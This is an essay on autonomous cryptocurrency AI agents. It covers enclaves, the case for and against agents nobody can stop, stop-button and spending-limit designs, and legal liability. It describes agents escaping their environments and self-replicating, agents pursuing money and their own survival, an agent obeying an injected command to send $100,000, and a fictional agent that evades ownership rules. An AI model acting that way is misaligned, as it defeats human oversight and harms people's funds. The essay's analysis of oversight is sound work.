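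A proof of no human control has value even if the agent is a bad trader. Suppose investors have $100,000 in an agent's wallet, and an operator with access to the money would have a 10% chance of stealing it all. The expected loss to theft is $10,000. With an enclave, the operator can steal only if at least one of four premises is false, those about the hardware, the code, the model's replies and future updates. If each premise is 95% likely to be true, there is a 19% chance that at least one is false, so the expected loss falls to about $1,900. Bad trades may cost the investors more than that, but the agent would have made the same trades without the enclave.

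This calculation is somewhat too favourable, because an operator who plans to steal is more likely to have left a way in. The benefit also disappears if investors read too much into the proof. If it persuades them to deposit $600,000 instead of $100,000, the expected loss to theft rises to about $11,000, more than before, and their trading losses will probably grow too.

A second benefit is that people can learn about the program from the agent's record. If an operator may have written some of the posts or chosen some of the trades, a good record could be the operator's work, and the operator can blame a bad one on the model. If the operator couldn't interfere, people can at least use the record to find out whether the agent is unreliable. The record still has to be complete, and a host can make it incomplete by blocking some of the agent's decisions.

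Honest operators benefit too. Ayrey had no way to prove that he hadn't typed the misspelled word that halved GOAT's price. An operator who has never had the password also can't leak it through carelessness or malware on a laptop.

A promise of no human control works best when it is narrow. In their magic show, Sun and colleagues promised only that the program would publish one post from each account and that the team would never have access to the volunteers' X tokens. They didn't call the program autonomous. Volunteers could understand the promise and programmers could check it against the code without believing anything about the program's character.

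## Should anyone build an agent that no human can stop?

tee_hee_he's makers kept the power to unplug its machine, and this did not weaken their claim that no human was writing its posts. Followers needed protection from a person secretly using the account, but they didn't need the agent to be impossible to switch off.

Removing the operator's power to steer an agent is a different goal from removing everyone's power to stop it, though people who build and study these agents often treat them as one. Someone who can steer an agent can steal its money or speak in its name without anyone noticing, while someone who can only stop it can do neither, and followers will usually see that it has stopped. Most of the reasons builders give are for removing the operator's power to steer, and few are for the more dangerous step of removing everyone's power to stop the agent.

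### The builders' case

Developers worry a great deal about theft by insiders. One told Hu and colleagues that the only solution was to run the agent in an enclave and prove each of its decisions cryptographically.

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, have a related problem. Their members typically vote on a blockchain about how to spend a common fund, but someone has to carry out the votes, and a human treasurer may favour friends, take bribes or resign. The creator of a social app argued that an agent can keep following the group's policy as people come and go, and that members can check on the blockchain whether it did what they voted for. A project called DeepGov uses AI "politicians" to help choose grants and publishes their settings so that anyone can rerun their predictions, but even its co-founder wants humans to stay in control.

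Other builders want protection from platforms and governments. Qu and colleagues expect developers to seek agents that are more independent, because an agent that depends on no single platform is a safer source of income. They also expect some people to release such agents as open experiments without seeking profit, and compare this with the early days of Bitcoin and the free software project GNU.

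Some builders value an agent's independence for its own sake. Nous Research regards an agent's accounts as its property and argues that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* says the aim is intelligence that can "persist, act, and compound under its own control". Another agent, Navir, is supposed to rent machines around the world and replace any that fail. According to P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence*, its promoters advertise that no single entity hosts, owns or controls it, but this claim is not a test result.

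| Aim | Does it require that nobody can stop the agent? |
|---|---|
| Prevent theft by insiders | No; someone who can only pause the agent can't take its money |
| Carry out a group's votes fairly | No, as long as nobody can use pauses to block particular payments |
| Resist censorship | Partly; a government could order the people with a stop button to use it |
| Keep running after its makers die | No; somebody else can take over the stop button |
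| Make the agent independent for its own sake | Yes |

Resistance to censorship is the strongest practical argument for an unstoppable agent, but it mainly supports spreading the power to stop the agent among many people in different countries. Anyone who wants to publish something a government dislikes can already put the text on a blockchain, which is far less risky than releasing a program that spends money and makes decisions.

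### What builders told interviewers

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who develop, fund or research decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from the 2025 Agentic Ethereum summit. They found interviewees by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, so most had a stake in the technology. One researcher coded the transcripts and the others reviewed the work. The study is a good guide to builders' arguments, but not to how common each one is.

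The interviewees' main motive was trust. They trusted machines more than people, trusted enclaves and blockchains to prevent tampering, and distrusted companies that concentrate power. They disagreed about how independent existing agents had become. A manager at a finance company pointed out that the models don't run on a blockchain and that the agents interact with people on centralised platforms.

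A developer at a cloud provider said that it is very hard to have a kill switch inside an enclave unless somebody builds it in from the start, and that it is hard to prove an agent has stopped for good. Attestation can't provide that proof, because an attestation quote can show that a program is running somewhere but not that it isn't running anywhere. Three other interviewees thought that cutting off an agent's support, such as its access to APIs, would be enough to stop it. Both views can be right, since today's agents are easy to stop but it is hard to guarantee that nobody will restart them.

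The creator of the social app had already seen agents publish posts that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. The creator suggested that a group of key holders could approve upgrades and freeze an agent if necessary. The cloud developer wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions.

Several interviewees said that an agent can't be responsible for what it does, because nobody can punish it. One developer's team hadn't launched the coin associated with its agent, but still expected to be legally responsible for the agent because "we control its liveliness". Hu and colleagues found that builders had deployed their agents without foreseeing many of these problems.

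The researchers say decentralised agents have no kill switch by default, and they argue that adding one defeats the purpose because it leaves humans in central control. That is true if one developer holds the switch. But if the switch can only pause the agent and needs several unrelated people to operate it, nobody gains access to the agent's passwords or money. Hu and colleagues leave room for such designs when they recommend "flexible fail-safes". They also write that deployers can't shut down an agent on this kind of infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with the developer who controlled an agent's "liveliness".

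### The case against

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, whether or not they have wallets and social media accounts. Someone might deploy one deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape the restricted environment it runs in. Tests they cite suggest that AI models could already copy themselves on a single machine but not yet spread to outside servers unaided.

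Allen and colleagues worry mainly that developers rarely manage to specify exactly what they want. The rewards used in training capture a goal only roughly, so an agent launched for a good purpose may still do harm. Money and continued operation are also useful for almost any goal, which gives many different agents a reason to pursue both. How anyone could reliably detect and shut down such an agent when no single party has the authority or ability to intervene is, for them, an open research question. They aren't hostile to the technology, and one of them works at Teleport, which helped build tee_hee_he.

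Being able to stop an agent limits the harm it can do. Suppose an agent starts doing $1,000 of harm a day. If people notice and stop it after three days, the harm comes to $3,000. Now suppose nobody can stop it and it has $600 for rent and model calls. That would last an agent like tee_hee_he about a year, by which time the harm would exceed $350,000. If the harmful activity also earns money, the agent could keep going after the $600 runs out.

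People may also stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. They can usually correct this mistake by restarting it, although a pause just before an election or during a market crash could do lasting damage. The argument for keeping a way to stop an agent is strongest when a wrongful pause would do little harm and the agent's own mistakes would be hard to undo.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that cryptocurrency makes those mistakes harder to undo. Juels is also an editor of the survey by Allen and colleagues, so the two works aren't independent. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had slipped it a command. Unlike a bank, a blockchain has nobody who can reverse such payments.

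Marino and Juels also describe an agent whose owner tells it to increase its wealth however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a blockchain contract. Switching off the agent wouldn't end the scheme, because the contract would keep taking victims' money. They therefore want researchers to also develop kill switches for the contracts that agents create.

An agent that starts out honest could also turn to crime. Qu and colleagues point out that illegal work may pay better for a program built to cover its own costs. They expect alignment, meaning training that gives a model the values its developers intend, to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

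Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin complained about "slop" in a broader criticism of self-sustaining agents. He was replying on X on 19 February 2026 to Sigil Wen, the developer of Automaton. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes Wen's claim to the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human".

Buterin objected that Automaton wasn't sovereign, because it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CryptoRank quotes him as saying that presenting it as sovereign encourages people to think that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored". He also objected to the goal itself, arguing that such agents lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, which gives people less chance to notice and correct what a system is doing. As AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, this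 raises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

Developers could answer the objection about OpenAI and Anthropic by running an open model in an enclave, but that would worsen the feedback problem. In an earlier post, quoted in CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks*, Buterin contrasted "independent self-replicating intelligent life", which he called AI done wrong, with "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that make people more capable.

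### Agents that outlive their owners

Someone might reasonably want an agent to maintain an archive or give to charity after their death. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, built a website where people draft instructions for such an agent and rehearse how it would behave. The website only simulates the agents. In the imagined future version, the instructions would become permanent once witnesses confirmed the death. The agent would receive the money set aside for it, and people could end it only through a procedure its owner had agreed to in advance.

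Hu and Long have published only four observations about early requests so far, but none of those requests requires an agent that nobody can stop. The requests were mostly personal. One participant wanted the agent to retouch their photos forever so that they wouldn't "look worse dead than I did alive". Christian participants wanted agents that would speak about them but never as them.

Wills and trusts offer a good reason to keep humans involved. People have to carry out a traditional will, and they can refuse. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and readers have *The Trial* because Brod refused. An agent that nobody could override might have burned it. Similarly, the common law limits how long some trusts can last so that the dead cannot govern the living indefinitely.

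Hu and Fangting are concerned with agents that lose their owners by accident. An owner may die or lose the key, or the members of a DAO may drift away. They call such an agent "feral", like a domestic animal that has gone wild. They then invent an Ethereum standard from the year 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, and look for ways to defeat it:

- A thief bribes witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and the owner's agents pass to the thief.
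- Automatic inheritance gives an heir a motive for murder.
- Stricter checks bring back the registrars and courts that blockchains were meant to replace.
- The agent pays people to pass identity checks on its behalf, names a human who doesn't exist as its heir, and inherits itself.

This is fiction, written partly in dialogue with language models, so it isn't evidence of how likely these events are. But it exposes a weakness in any rule that requires an agent to have a human owner, because the registered owner may not be watching the agent.

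An expiry date would be simpler. The program could return its money and shut down unless a responsible person renewed it each year, so an agent that everyone forgot about would stop. An institution could also take over the owner's role. Hu and colleagues report that Andy Ayrey considered a charitable trust to hold Truth Terminal's assets, with trustees to guide its development.

### How to stop an agent without steering it

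A badly designed stop button can let whoever holds it steer the agent. Someone who can pause a trading agent for a minute at a time can choose which of its trades go through, as a host can. Every pause should therefore be public and last for a fixed minimum, such as a day. Depositors should still be able to withdraw their money during a pause.

The stop button also has to work when the host is hostile. If the agent stops only when it receives a stop message, the host can block that message. A safer program would check a blockchain for a fresh permit every hour and pause if it can't find one. The host could then pause the agent by cutting its connection, but hosts can pause agents anyway. Every copy that runs the approved code would also need the permit, which partly addresses the developer's worry about agents starting up again.

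A **timed return of control**, like tee_hee_he's release of its passwords after seven days, limits how long a bad agent can run out of reach, but after the release there is no proof of who is posting. If the aim is only to end an experiment, the program could publish a final message and shut down without releasing any passwords.

**Several people could hold a public stop button.** A contract could withdraw the agent's permit when enough members of a named group vote to do so. The group would resemble the signers who approve code updates, except that a corrupt group could stop the agent but not steal from it.

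Requiring fewer votes makes an agent easier to stop quickly, but also easier to silence. Suppose there are seven holders, and each has a 60% chance of responding within an hour, independently of the others. If any three can stop the agent, the chance of stopping it within the hour is about 90%. If it takes five, the chance is about 42%. But a government or a rival that wants to silence the agent has to win over only three people in the first case, compared with five in the second. For an agent that manages money, three is probably better, because a wrongful pause is easier to repair than lost money.

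**Spending limits.** Allen and colleagues suggest caps and limits on the rate of transactions, enforced on the blockchain. A contract that holds the money can enforce its cap even if a thief extracts the agent's key from the enclave. The most an agent can lose is roughly

daily limit × days until somebody stops it

If an agent has $100,000 in its wallet and can spend at most $2,000 a day, stopping it after three days keeps the loss to $6,000. If no one stops it, the money is gone in 50 days, so the limit mainly gives people time to act. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip. But spending limits also make the agent miss large opportunities, and they don't prevent harmful posts.

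A program can automatically suspend an agent that spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. Allen and colleagues compare this with the circuit breakers that halt a stock market during a panic. No human has to be awake or choose the moment. But a rule that misfires on 1% of days will suspend a well-behaved agent three or four times a year, and an attacker may be able to trigger it on purpose. The choice of signal also matters. One developer said that Spore.fun's automatic switch stopped an agent whose coin had fallen in value for two weeks, which measures the agent's popularity rather than the harm it does.

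**Keys bound to human rules.** *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software that checks every payment against eight rules, including a budget, a list of permitted recipients and a minimum balance. Requests that break a rule go to the owner's device for approval. Raising a spending limit requires a biometric check, and the owner can freeze any agent at any time.

Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or referring at most 5% of legitimate ones, with a typical delay of under 200 milliseconds. These figures are untested hypotheses. The protection depends on the agent being unable to sign a payment without going through the checks.

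This design suits a personal assistant that spends its owner's money. It gives up operator independence, because the software derives each agent's keys from a master secret that the owner holds. For a fund with outside investors, developers could keep the rules but create the key inside the enclave, so that humans could only freeze the agent.

| Design | Who can stop the agent | What it gives up |
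|---|---|---|
| Timed return | Whoever receives the passwords, after the deadline | Proof of who is posting after that date |
| Shared stop button | Enough members of a named group | Some resistance to censorship |
| Spending limit | Nobody; it only slows losses | Large payments and quick trades |
| Automatic suspension | A rule in the code | Reliability, because of false alarms |
| Owner's rules and master key | The owner | Independence from the owner |

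These designs work best in combination. An agent that manages other people's money could have a spending limit, automatic suspension after sudden losses, and a shared pause button for problems the rules don't cover. These protections belong in code that nobody can update. Any contracts the agent creates need their own pause button.

Developers can also use the same tools to prove that humans *are* in charge. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) describes a project called "proof of control", led by Tricia Wang of the Advanced AI Society. Its agents would have to prove they have permission for each action and could not falsify their own logs. The Linux Foundation hosts the first version of the standard.

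### Who is legally responsible?

US rules on moving money depend on identifying an operator. In 2013 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, said that people who exchange or administer virtual currency are money transmitters, but people who merely use it are not. In 2019 it added mixers, services that pool payments to hide who paid whom. An agent that trades its own money looks more like a user, while one that moves money for customers could fall under the rules, but only if somebody counts as running it.

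The prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, tested this approach. Nobody could change its core contracts, but its developers kept working on the service around them. Allen and colleagues explain that the legal argument was based on this continuing work, not on their having written the code. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. In a separate case in November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't impose sanctions on the unchangeable contracts, because nobody could own or control them.

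Prosecutors also have to connect a service to a person. In September 2026 another appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

By this reasoning, someone who pays an agent's rent, updates its code and takes its profits looks like an operator, even without its wallet key. Someone who launched the agent years ago and has had no role since is harder to classify. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is when an agent itself funds and runs a service, but they don't settle the question.

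A rule based on control can also reward the wrong behaviour. If developers are responsible for an agent because they can switch it off, they may conclude that removing the switch is the safest legal choice. That would be risky, because other areas of law don't require continuing control for liability. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida judge who in 2025 let a product liability case against a chatbot's developers proceed after a teenager's suicide. The ruling didn't decide whether the developers were liable, but it treated the chatbot as a product whose makers could be sued.

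Some scholars propose making the agent a legal person, as a company is, so that victims can sue it. Qu and colleagues warn that developers could use such an agent to avoid liability. They prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while people who enable or profit from it remain liable, especially those who left out required safeguards. Seizure works for a stablecoin that its issuer can freeze, but not for ether in a wallet whose key no human has. A bond or insurance policy, which they also mention, would be more dependable if the developer had to provide it before launch.

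Liability can discourage people from launching a dangerous agent, but Hu and colleagues point out that a government could punish everyone who launched one and still be unable to stop it. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Most joke accounts and trading agents fall outside those categories, but the makers of an agent that decided who gets a loan could not lawfully offer it in the EU without a way to stop it.
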